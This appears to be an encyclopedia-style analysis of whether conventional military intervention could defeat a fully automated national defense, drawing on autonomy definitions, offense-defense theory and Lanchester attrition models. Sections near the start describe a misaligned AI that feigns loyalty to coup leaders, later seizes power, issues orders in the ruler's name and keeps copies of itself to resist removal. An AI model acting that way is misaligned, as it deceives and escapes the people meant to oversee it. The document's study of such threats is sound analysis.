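# Conventional military intervention against a fully automated national defense

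## What a fully automated defense is and what defeating it would mean

A fully automated national defense is one in which machines do the sensing, deciding, fighting and resupply without needing any human. No state has one. The idea comes up mainly because such a defense might be controlled by a ruler who no longer depends on soldiers, or by an AI system that has displaced the ruler. The question is whether other states could still intervene successfully, which here means using conventional, non-nuclear force to disable the defense or remove whoever controls it. The intervening forces may also have many drones, but they have human leaders and suffer human casualties.

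### Degrees of autonomy

Most discussions use American definitions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is "operator-supervised" if an operator can watch and break off an attack, but it is still autonomous because it can attack without the operator's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, though it may do nearly everything else unaided, including finding, tracking and ranking potential targets, timing the shot and homing in. People also describe a human who supervises as "on the loop" and one who chooses the targets as "in the loop". A remotely operated platform has an operator somewhere else, and its weapons may have any degree of autonomy.

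The same drone hardware can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its orders. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets at once, and the department accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when ordered to attack the tank column on a certain road, and autonomous when ordered to attack every tank of a certain model.

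The definition also covers weapons that armies have had for decades, such as missile interceptors, landmines and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions (Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A single weapon's category can also depend on its operating mode, as with C-RAM, a system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells (Lieber Institute, *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum and notes that there is no accepted benchmark for a "fully autonomous" weapon. A state can therefore own thousands of autonomous weapons and still be far from having an automated defense.

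The American directive's omissions matter more to an intervening force. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon. It therefore excludes the robot truck that brings up missiles, the machine that repairs the launcher and the factory that builds the next launcher. That makes sense for a policy about the use of force, but how long a defense can keep fighting depends on those machines. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, makes the related complaint that the definition should also cover the software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 wording in a draft dated November 3.

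### The parts of the defense

The same three steps (remote piloting, partial autonomy, full autonomy) also apply to the rest of a national defense, though less exactly to the parts that nobody pilots.

| Part | People steer it | Machines do part of the work | No human needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Operators watch radar, camera and satellite feeds and report what they see | Software flags likely targets and a person confirms them | Software merges the feeds and passes targets straight to weapons |
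| Air defense | A crew aims and fires each gun or missile | The system tracks and ranks incoming aircraft; the crew chooses which to engage | Once on, the system engages whatever fits its rules |
| Strike drones | A pilot flies the drone into the target over a radio or fiber-optic link | The pilot picks the target and the drone homes in on it | The drone gets an area and a class of target and does the rest |
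| Ground robots | A driver steers the vehicle by remote control | The vehicle follows a route and calls a driver when it gets stuck | Vehicles carry supplies, lay mines and fight without drivers |
| Logistics and repair | People load, drive and fix, with remote-controlled machines on dangerous stretches | Software predicts what units need; people load and repair | Machines load, deliver, find faults and swap parts |
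| Factories | Workers run the machine tools | Robots do the repetitive steps and people keep them running | Plants turn materials into weapons without workers |
| Command | Officers plan and give orders | Software proposes plans and assigns drones; an officer approves | Software decides what to strike, when and with what |

Actual forces sit mostly in the left and middle columns. According to the CSIS paper, a typical strike in Ukraine with a single first-person-view drone (a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera) still takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. CSIS also finds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, even for individual drones. But it names a "fully autonomous" Russian drone, the V2U, as the closest example, so the line between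 partial and full autonomy is evidently not sharp.

Automating a drone's navigation and targeting changes what an attacker can usefully hit. A remotely piloted drone depends on its link. Jamming, a hill or enough distance can break that link, and most such drones then crash or drift off course. A drone that navigates and finds targets by itself doesn't have this weakness, so a good part of today's defense against drones doesn't work on it. It still needs a charged battery and a warhead, and it needs a replacement if it destroys itself on impact. An attacker who can no longer cut the link therefore has more reason to strike depots, the power supply and factories.

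Command is the hardest part to place in the table. Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management software, already combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' chatbot messages, and officers decide what to do with the result. If software made those decisions too, a human might still be in charge, even with "no human needed in the loop." Hepworth and colleagues use Australian military doctrine to separate command, which covers authority, responsibility and the decision about what to achieve, from control, which concerns carrying out orders. A ruler could keep command and hand all control to machines by stating an aim and some limits and leaving the method to them.

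### Two possible controllers

In one version of the problem, a human ruler controls the machines. In the other, the ruler has been displaced by a misaligned AI, which is an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

A defense controlled by people can come under the control of its AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In their scenario, people seize power with AI systems that only appear to share their aims, and the coup might well succeed for a time, until the systems take power themselves. Other governments might not notice the change, since an AI could go on issuing orders in the ruler's name.

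The two controllers also differ as physical targets. A ruler has one body and will eventually die, while an AI does not age, and its operators or the AI itself can store copies in many places (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in*, Forethought, 2023). Removing it could mean destroying or cutting off every computer that holds a copy, some perhaps in other countries. But running a large AI system at scale takes buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a person. The two may also differ in what they would give up under pressure.

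### Why outside force comes into it

People have usually had ways to stop their country's ruler without foreign help, because even a dictator needs troops, civil servants and workers. The strongest of these is that soldiers can refuse to shoot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and they worry that automation removes it. If robots and drones that obey one person can fully replace soldiers, that person no longer has to persuade anyone. Strikes and civil disobedience also lose their force once machines do the work. After taking power, the ruler could replace even the allies who helped.

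The argument depends on AI well beyond what existed when the paper was written, and on a design choice, because machines could also be built to refuse orders. The paper predicts real pressure to make military AI follow the law as well as its commander, and says AI systems probably will not be slavishly loyal by default. But a machine that refuses has to judge which orders are illegal, possibly in a constitutional crisis in which the courts and the head of state disagree, and armies may not want to trust it with that judgment. A war scare could also push a government to deploy the systems before anyone has settled this. Automation removes the check that soldiers provide unless someone builds a replacement, and according to the paper it is worryingly plausible that nobody will.

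Their scenarios start with a partly automated defense. They note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Holding off a foreign coalition takes far more force. A ruler who took power with a small robot force might therefore have a weak national defense for months or years while factories built more robots, and an intervention in that period would be a different undertaking from a later one.

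*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers what happens if the regime survives that long. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper reviews what has brought governments down: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technology that favors new values, and rebellion. Some rebellions are launched or allowed by the regime's own supporters, and others succeed although the supporters resist. Loyal AI in the critical jobs would end the first kind, and a large enough gap in power between regime and population would make the second implausible. Waiting for the ruler to die is also a poor strategy. The paper cites Anders Sandberg's analysis that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that most dictators fall for other reasons,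 and automation would remove some of them.

That leaves foreign intervention. Their main historical example is Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. They argue that an AI-run institution could protect itself from outsiders for millions of years, but they assume it has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up. A single automated state with strong rivals does not meet that condition. The case for intervention fails, however, if the automated state is far ahead of everyone else in AI, which Davidson and his co-authors think is possible. Outside force is therefore an option only between these two cases, when the regime is secure against its own people but other states are still strong enough to try.

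### What would count as defeating it

An intervening coalition could want at least three different things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The least demanding goal is to disable particular systems, such as a set of radars, a drone factory, or the data center that runs the command software. The attackers need to know where the target is and get enough weapons through to it, perhaps from far outside the country, and then they can leave. The target stays disabled only until it is repaired, so if machines can rebuild a radar site in a week, the effect of destroying it lasts a week.

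To compel the defense's controller to yield, the attackers must threaten something the controller values more than what they are demanding. The controller must also be able to call off the machines and must believe that the attack will stop afterward. Destroying many launchers does not ensure any of these conditions. A coalition could destroy half the air defenses without getting what it wants, or it could succeed after one night of attacks.

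Occupying the country to replace the government is the most demanding goal. People have to enter, stay supplied and hold cities for months or years, within reach of any machines that still work. Even in an air war, attackers may need large forces to protect their own people. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on the night of April 2, 2026, the operation to bring home its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. Beaten soldiers can surrender or go home, but an autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its command may carry on with its last orders, depending on how its designers set it up. However, if the attackers capture or hack the command system, they might switch off the whole defense at once, which no one can do to an army of people.

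Achieving one of these aims can help achieve another. If the same machines guard the border and suppress the population, destroying enough of them would narrow the gap in power that made rebellion hopeless, and the country's own people might remove the government without any occupation. *AGI and Lock-in* does not discuss this route, but it follows from the paper's reasons for thinking that rebellion would fail.

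All three aims depend heavily on who controls the air. Air superiority is enough control of the air to carry out one's own operations without prohibitive interference. Air denial is the less demanding goal of keeping an opponent from gaining air superiority, without holding it oneself, and it may be enough for a defender. Suppression of air defenses means attacks that destroy or disrupt the opponent's radars, missiles and air defense command, and it is the usual way for an attacker to make the airspace safe enough to use. On the ground, the kill zone is the belt on both sides of a front line in which drones find and strike most things that move. Precise mass refers to accurate weapons that are cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Until recently, most accurate weapons were too expensive for that.

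### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has fought a defense like this or is close to having one. Even the United States is still setting up the headquarters for its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and that it had no permanent commander at the start of December. The evidence is therefore indirect. Theory and attrition models address whether automation favors the attacker and when numbers beat quality. The war in Ukraine shows what drones do to a ground attack and how much of a war effort machines can handle so far. Air campaigns against Ukraine and Iran show how national air defenses with human crews hold up, and older bombing campaigns show how often governments yield without an occupation. Exercises and written scenarios come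 closest to a fully automated defense, but they depend on their designers' assumptions. The law and history of human shields bear on the problem of civilians living among the machines, which would remain even if the machines were defeated.

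## Theory: whether automation favors the attacker or the defender

Political scientists use offense-defense theory to study whether it is easier, in a given period, to take territory or to hold it. They developed it mostly to explain why wars start, since even a peaceful state has reason to strike first if attacking is easy. The same concepts apply here, where the only question is who would win.

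Robert Jervis wrote the founding article of offense-defense theory in 1978. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis described the balance both by how far a state's money goes on attack compared with defense and by how much a state gains from moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) treated moving first as a separate matter. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to beat $1 billion of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1.

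The defense has the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold ground than to advance, destroy the defending force and take ground. The usual reasons are physical. Defenders fire from cover while attackers cross open ground, only a few attackers can cross a river or sea at a time, and an advance stretches the attacker's supply lines. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's force to break through. The rule applies to a single point on the front, so an attacker with no overall advantage can still reach 3 to 1 somewhere by massing its forces there instead of attacking along the whole front.

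### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a fixed cost ratio assumes the ratio needed to win stays the same as both sides spend more. Even if $3 billion beats $1 billion, $6 billion may not beat $2 billion. In their example, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go around the half wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and Germany's plan in 1940 depended on that gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might well have done better.

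Their model of a ground invasion works as follows. The front has N points where an attack could come. The attacker needs B times the defender's force at a point to break through there. Neither side can usefully put more than M units at one point, because crowded troops block each other and make an easier target for artillery. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and so spreads its total force, D, evenly. The attacker packs as many points as it can up to the limit. At a fully packed point, the force that gets through is

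M − B × (D / N)

or nothing, if that number is negative. Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a case with ten points, a required ratio of 2 to 1 and a limit of one unit per point. If the two sides have equal forces, the formula gives these results:

| Total force on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Force that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
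| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Increasing the forces on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. The share of attackers who get through never rises, so the attacker's early gain comes from getting a large enough force inside to have an effect.

The ratio of attacking to defending units needed to get one unit through also rises. The attacker needs 1.8 units against a defender with 2, 5 against 4, and 10 against 4.5. Beyond that no attacker is big enough, because the limit on crowding applies however many troops are waiting behind. A coalition that plans to win by outspending an automated state could therefore succeed up to a certain density of robots but fail above it, however much it spends.

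That result is less solid than it looks, because the model has only one round of fighting. With five units on each side, all the attackers and defenders at a point are destroyed, so a second wave could get through unless replacements had arrived. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that the pattern would usually hold with more rounds, but they had not explored this in depth. For an automated defense, the main issue may be whether depots and factories can refill a gap before the attacker sends more units.

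The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model fairly well. Allied deception made the Germans guard many plausible beaches, and the Allies concentrated on five. The Allies still suffered heavy losses, and Sword Beach was so congested that they were probably close to the limit of how densely they could usefully concentrate troops. Germany could have guarded every plausible beach if both sides had had much larger forces, and the Allies could not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both sides' forces had been much smaller.

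### Missiles, drones and interceptors

The same pattern should appear wherever a fully covered point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, and one uncovered point is enough for the attacker to do harm. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which A missiles meet D interceptors, shared out evenly. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

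Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that interceptors work 70% of the time and every surviving missile hits. If 100 missiles meet 200 interceptors, nine get through. If 1,000 meet 2,000, 90 get through, far more than it takes to destroy a radar station. The defender can compensate, but the number of interceptors must grow faster than the number of missiles. Holding 300 missiles to about eight hits takes 900 interceptors, four and a half times as many for three times the missiles. A solid wall of interceptors would solve this problem, but they would get in each other's way and might destroy one another.

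Interceptor drones could do better because they can hover, coordinate their movements closely and, if they survive the first encounter, take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible, though far from certain, that defenders could eventually fill the air around a target with interceptors. Until then, they expect larger swarms to help the attacker. They also warn that the argument matters less if guns or other weapons stop most of the attacking drones.

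Cheap attackers have prompted cheap defenders before. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?*, an article about whether autonomy favors insurgents, describes the small torpedo boats of the late 19th century, which some French naval thinkers expected to make Britain's big ships indefensible. Navies responded with nets, fast-firing guns and the destroyer, a new kind of ship that was also small and fast. The article also cites weapons that countermeasures did not catch up with, such as advanced ballistic missiles.

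"Attacker" here means whoever is shooting at a target, and in an intervention both sides do that. The coalition fires at radars and power stations. The automated state, although it is defending its territory, sends drones against the coalition's ships, airfields and convoys. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a scenario by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan in which millions of cheap drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts. If swarms keep getting through, a coalition can more easily disable particular systems inside the country from a distance, but it will find occupation harder because it has to bring people within the drones' reach.

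A simpler version of the invasion model applies to software. Suppose a system has ten unknown flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. If each finds five, the attacker can expect to hold 2.5 flaws that the defender has missed, but if each finds all ten, the defender has missed none. A missed flaw matters a good deal for an army of machines because it could expose every drone that runs the same code.

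Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that the reassuring end of this curve depends on the defender continuing to invest in security, which many companies don't do. They also note that systems change and that even bug fixes can add flaws. An automated state would presumably protect its command software well, but its electricity companies and parts suppliers might not keep investing in security. A wartime government that sends its drones new software every week would also keep adding flaws for attackers to find.

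### Whether equipment decides the balance

All of this assumes that weapons and numbers determine the balance. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, doubts that weapons have often done so. He examined railroads, the new artillery and small arms that began to appear in the 19th century, the tank, and nuclear weapons, and challenged the conventional division of innovations into those that favor offense and those that favor defense. The tank is hard to classify because German tanks led the breakthrough into France in 1940, but a properly concentrated French tank reserve might have cut them off.

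Lieber allows that technology occasionally favors one side, and it appears to do so at the front in Ukraine, where Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, finds that drones currently favor the defense. But long-range drones also let both countries hit factories far behind the front. The war since 2022 therefore supports Lieber's doubts about classing each technology as favoring only attack or only defense, though it is hard to reconcile with a reading of his work in which technology hardly matters. He also concludes that beliefs about the offense-defense balance have little effect on whether wars break out, but this doesn't bear on who would win a war against an automated defense.

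Stephen Biddle objects that force employment, meaning how troops and weapons are used in combat, matters more than equipment. In *Military Power* (2004) he described a "modern system" of cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and small units that move independently. Armies that master it can survive modern firepower that inflicts terrible losses on similarly armed forces that haven't. Biddle still takes numbers into account. An earlier and much more detailed model that he and colleagues built in 1991 also predicts that extra forces help the attacker at low density and the defender at high density.

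The drone war in Ukraine has reopened this argument. Salinas and LeVay, in *Is the age of drones really the age of poor maneuver?*, accept that drones are lethal but ask whether clumsy attacks explain some of the effects credited to them. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that the change is real because cheap drones produce a "mass effect" that challenges the principle of concentrating force. He expects production of cheap precise weapons to accelerate. If Davis is right, part of Biddle's method of attack stops working, because an attacker who disperses to survive still has to concentrate somewhere to break through. The war doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations, because neither army has controlled the air over the front and nobody has seen a skilled, well-supported force try to break through.

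In a defense without soldiers, force employment is built into the software. An army needs years to train good tactics into its troops, while a state could copy them to every robot within hours, along with any mistakes in them. If Biddle is right, the advantage would then go to whichever side adapts faster. That may not be the automated side, since a human-led force could also use AI to plan its attacks.

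*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) applied Biddle's idea to the air. It argued that drones don't shift the balance toward offense, because air defenses and electronic warfare can stop them. It also argued that drones don't make weak states equal to strong ones, because drones need expensive supporting systems and highly trained people, and that they don't eliminate close combat, because ground forces can hide. The evidence came from Libya, Syria and the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh.

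Nagorno-Karabakh was the hard case because drones seemed to have won that war. Azerbaijan used some of the same drone models that air defenses had shot down in Libya and Syria, and in the opening phase they destroyed around 60 air defense systems. Calcara and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of Armenia's air defenses, which were mostly old, poorly connected and badly operated. Azerbaijan also converted old Antonov An-2 light aircraft to remote control and flew them as bait. Armenian radars gave away their positions when they switched on to track the aircraft, and Azerbaijan hit the radars with anti-radiation missiles and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Armenia did better after it received modern jammers and missiles, but they came too late and in small numbers. Azerbaijan's defense budget was also more than three times Armenia's in 2020, after being about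 equal in 2000.

The study covers only large drones, those above 600 kilograms that fly at medium altitude for many hours. For those drones, the first claim has held up well. Four of the five authors repeated it a few months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), and again in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (2023). The claim doesn't apply well to the small drones that now dominate the front, because they are cheap enough to lose by the thousand and jamming doesn't stop all of them.

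The claim about weak and strong states holds up less well, since small drones have let Ukraine make up for some of its shortages against a much larger opponent. But the part about people still holds, because the drones need human crews. Soldiers also still fight at close range, although getting there has become much more dangerous.

Calcara and colleagues explain the success and failure of drones largely by the skill of the humans around them. In a fully automated defense, software must supply this skill instead. If it can, Calcara and colleagues' strongest reason for skepticism no longer applies; otherwise, the automated state resembles Armenia in 2020, which had plenty of machines but used them poorly.

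### The defender's advantages

The defender can prepare its ground by digging in launchers, laying mines, measuring distances in advance and hiding drones along the attacker's likely routes. Machines make this cheaper, because a drone in a sealed box can wait for months without food, heat or relief. Kallenborn adds in *Swords and Shields* that defensive weapons don't need to be mobile and can be built for a known battlefield. They should therefore cost less than offensive ones, and a defender could afford more of them. This argument holds for mines and fixed guns but is weaker for drones, since an interceptor has to fly about as fast as whatever it is chasing.

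Short supply lines also help the defender. A coalition from overseas has to bring fuel, ammunition and spare parts across a sea that the defender's drones can reach, while the defender brings them from the next province. The defender can also use the national grid, which matters more for machines than for soldiers. The grid can power radars, jammers, lasers and data centers and recharge drones, whereas an invading force has to carry its own fuel and generators. However, the grid is vulnerable because its substations are easy to find.

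Kallenborn argues that control of the environment favors the defender. Machine vision depends on its training data, so a system that recognizes a tank on a sunny day may miss it in fog, in snow or behind a tree. Researchers have fooled self-driving cars by putting stickers on a stop sign. Because a defender controls its own territory, it can collect years of training data where it expects to fight and use decoys and smoke there to confuse an attacker's machines. Russia's Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat vehicle, performed badly in the unfamiliar environment of Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometers away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving.

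However, some of the Uran-9's problems came from bad engineering, and attackers can use deception as well as defenders, as Azerbaijan did when it fooled the Armenian radars. A coalition could send decoys at an automated air defense every night to see which ones draw fire and to use up missiles that the defender can't easily replace. A radar crew might learn to distrust the decoys after the second night, while software might adapt faster or not at all, depending on who updates it.

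### The attacker's advantages

The attacker chooses when and where to fight. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this choice makes gaps in the defense useful to the attacker, because a defender who knew where the attack was coming could put its whole reserve there. Constant surveillance by drones and satellites makes surprise harder. Drones also weaken the model's assumption that reinforcements don't arrive during a battle, since drones based well behind the front could fly to the point under attack.

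Weather can restore some of the attacker's surprise. In 2020, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city of Shusha undetected. Fog then grounded Azerbaijan's drones, and the attackers took the city from some 2,000 Armenian troops in street fighting. Fog would help attackers on foot even more against an automated defense, at least until the defender adds sensors that don't depend on cameras.

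The attacker's next advantage is concentration, which drones have reduced the most. In the ten-point example, five units of defenders close the front. If drones halve the density at which attacking troops can safely gather and don't affect the defender's limit, 2.5 units are enough. This is Davis's point expressed in the model, and it applies mainly to people and large vehicles. An attacker can concentrate *fire* without concentrating troops by sending drones and missiles from many places to arrive in the same minute.

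Finally, an attacker can study a fixed target, such as a power station or a chip factory, for years and choose when to strike, while the defender has to protect it every day. Automation should increase this advantage because an automated defense relies more on such sites. The defender can bury, copy or disperse them, but that costs money, and the coalition can see which ones the defender has neglected.

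### Which advantages depend on people

Most of the advantages come from geography and survive without humans. A few depend on people being present on one side or the other.

| Advantage | Belongs to | If the defender has no people |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared ground | Defender | Remains, and machines can wait in it longer |
| Short supply lines | Defender | Remain, with no food or medical care to deliver |
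| Fixed power | Defender | Matters more, and so does its loss |
| A confusing environment | Defender | Works against the attacker's machines, less well against its people |
| Determination to defend home | Defender | Disappears, except among civilians who support the regime |
| Choice of time and place | Attacker | Remains, but machines don't get tired or bored on watch |
| Concentration | Attacker | Remains for weapons, and costs more lives if troops have to gather |
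| Fixed targets | Attacker | Matters more |
| Shock and panic | Attacker | Disappears |

Attackers lose the benefit of shock when the defenders are machines. The invasion model assumes that attackers have to destroy every defender at a point before they can pass it. This is far too pessimistic for attacks on human armies, because units run, surrender or stop fighting long before the last soldier is dead, and much of the art of attack consists of making them do so. The assumption is close to right for machines, because a robot with ammunition and power keeps shooting even when surrounded. An attacker who expects a collapse after the first breakthrough, as in France in 1940, might instead have to clear the country area by area, unless the defenders' shared command software fails.

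The population may also become an advantage for the attacker rather than the defender. As an invader advances, it normally faces more hostile civilians and has to leave more troops behind to guard roads. But if the regime rules through robots and its people hate it, some civilians would help the coalition instead.

### Why the comparison is lopsided

Offense-defense theorists usually assume that both sides have the same technology, then consider whether it favors the attacker or the defender. Here only the defender has removed people from its forces, which makes three of the theory's assumptions doubtful.

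Both sides can expand their forces at the same time. Doubling the number of factories can double robot production, while a soldier takes about 20 years to raise. But the coalition can build drones too, and it may have several large economies behind it. Its limit is the work it still reserves for people, such as approving strikes, holding cities and governing them afterward. A larger economy also gives a less than proportional advantage if each additional drone adds less than the one before. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* asks whether 20 lethal drones are really worth ten times as much as one in a firefight, and nobody has a good answer.

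Another assumption is that both sides' losses can be measured the same way. Garfinkel and Dafoe list three measures: money, military capability, and how much the loss hurts. They note that the last often matters most for strategy and is the hardest to measure. If a coalition loses one soldier for every 50 robots it destroys, it may come out ahead financially but lose support at home, while the regime has no soldiers' deaths to explain. A coalition can narrow this difference by sending machines wherever it can, which would also make the intervention easier to begin. Kallenborn lists that effect among the ways autonomy could favor the offense.

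Some tools help one side more than the other. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* notes that some weapons are useful only against equipment that one side has, as shoulder-fired missiles are against helicopters. Decoys and corrupted training data similarly favor the coalition, to the extent that its own people check what its machines detect. Jamming favors the defender, because it mainly hurts the side that steers its machines remotely. The coalition could give its drones more autonomy to avoid the effects of jamming, but they would then be easier to fool.

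All of these differences get worse for the coalition if it waits while the factories run. In the ten-point example, a large enough attack defeats a defender with four units but not one with five. If the defender adds robots every month, the date of the attack could therefore matter more than the size of the coalition's budget.

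## Attrition models: when numbers beat quality

Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model counts how many attackers get past a defended line. Attrition models track both sides' losses over time, so analysts can use them to estimate how many cheap machines it takes to beat a smaller number of better ones. The best known are Lanchester's laws, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 in work on air warfare.

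### The square law

Suppose every aircraft in a battle can always find a target and destroys enemy aircraft at a steady rate. A side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how good they are. In the notation of MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, R red aircraft with effectiveness r fight G green aircraft with effectiveness g:

red's losses per day = g × G

green's losses per day = r × R

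Dividing one line by the other removes time from the problem. For each aircraft that green loses, red loses (g × G) / (r × R). Adding up the losses over the whole battle, which takes one step of calculus, gives a quantity that stays the same throughout:

r × R² − g × G²

If this number is positive at the start, it is still positive at the end, so green runs out first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the *square* of its numbers. Doubling each aircraft's effectiveness doubles that strength, but doubling the number of aircraft quadruples it, because the extra aircraft add firepower and give the enemy more targets to get through.

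The square law describes aimed fire in which everyone can reach everyone else. MacKay calls this "a constant bloody mêlée".

### The linear law

Numbers count for less when several fighters can't attack the same enemy at once. Soldiers with swords in a narrow pass, for example, fight one-on-one. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) interprets the linear law as a series of such duels.

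Unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood where tanks are hiding, gives the same result for another reason. A shell is more likely to hit something if the wood holds more tanks, so each side's losses depend on both sides' numbers. Dividing one side's losses by the other's cancels the numbers and leaves a fixed rate of exchange. The quantity that stays the same is now

r × R − g × G

and strength is simply effectiveness times numbers. Under the square law a few more soldiers can make up for poor skill, but under the linear law they can't, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out.

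The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013) explains why Lanchester thought air combat differed from the ground war of the time. When two massed armies meet along a wide front, the larger one fires more but is also a bigger target. An intervention would probably involve both kinds of fighting, with the air battle closer to the square law.

### 300 aircraft against 950

The choice of attrition law can decide who wins. An example comes from *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes it, 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper ones, and each of the 300 is nine times as effective.

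Under the square law, the strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, so the side with cheap aircraft wins with that many left. Under the linear law, the strengths are 9 × 300 = 2,700 and 950. The difference is 1,750, which we divide by nine to find that the side with superior aircraft wins with about 194 of its 300 left.

Small changes in numbers or effectiveness can also reverse the square-law victory. The two sides are equal at 900 cheap aircraft. With 850, the superior side wins and has about 99 aircraft left. With 950, the cheap side wins if each superior aircraft is nine times as effective as a cheap one, but loses if it is 11 times as effective. The swarm wins "every time", as ScienceBlog reports, only because these equations leave out chance.

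ScienceBlog also describes the superior fighters as killing nine aircraft for every one lost. Taken literally, that is the linear law's fixed exchange rate, and they would win. Under the square law, they kill nine for every one lost only while the two sides have equal numbers. In this battle, they would destroy 646 aircraft and lose all 300 of their own, a ratio of about two to one.

Past battles don't settle which law to use. MacKay reports that the laws fit poorly to large battles with detailed records, such as Kursk in 1943, and suspects that good records tend to come from a series of small engagements rather than a single large one. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) fits German losses at Kursk with errors below 0.5%, compared with 7% for the standard equations early in the battle. But fitting a model to a past battle is much easier than predicting a new one.

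Other researchers have let the exponent on numbers vary and found very different values for different battles. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies an exponent of 0.7. With that exponent, numbers would matter even less than under the linear law.

| Exponent on numbers | Cheap aircraft needed to match the 300 |
|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 |
| 1.5 (a compromise that some analysts use) | about 1,300 |
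| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 |
| 0.7 (Hartley's battles) | about 6,900 |

Hartley's figure comes from human armies, in which many troops are never in contact with the enemy at the same time, so it can't be applied directly to aircraft. Still, it suggests that using the square law as a starting point favors numbers.

MacKay also gives a reason why the square law might fail in this kind of contest. A few superior aircraft facing a large group can easily find targets, while most of the group may be unable to get into a position to shoot. In MacKay's equations for this situation, the superior side's losses don't depend on the size of the group. In the RAND example, by the time the 300 are down to 150, the 950 are down to about 229. If the square law applies from then on, the superior side wins with about 129 left.

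Splitting up the larger force has a similar effect. If the 950 are divided into two equal groups and the 300 can fight them one after the other, the 300 win with about 200 left, even under the square law. This matters for an automated state that has spread its drones across a country, because the outcome depends on how many can reach the battle in time, however many it has in total.

### RAND's four competitions

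In the RAND study, Heitzenrater and colleagues ask how AI would change four "building block" competitions in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They don't simulate a war, and they call the study a preliminary assessment.

They use the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War, to check how large an advantage in quality can get. According to ScienceBlog, they estimate that it was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller plane, so under the square law three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to beat it. They suggest that nine to one is about the most a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

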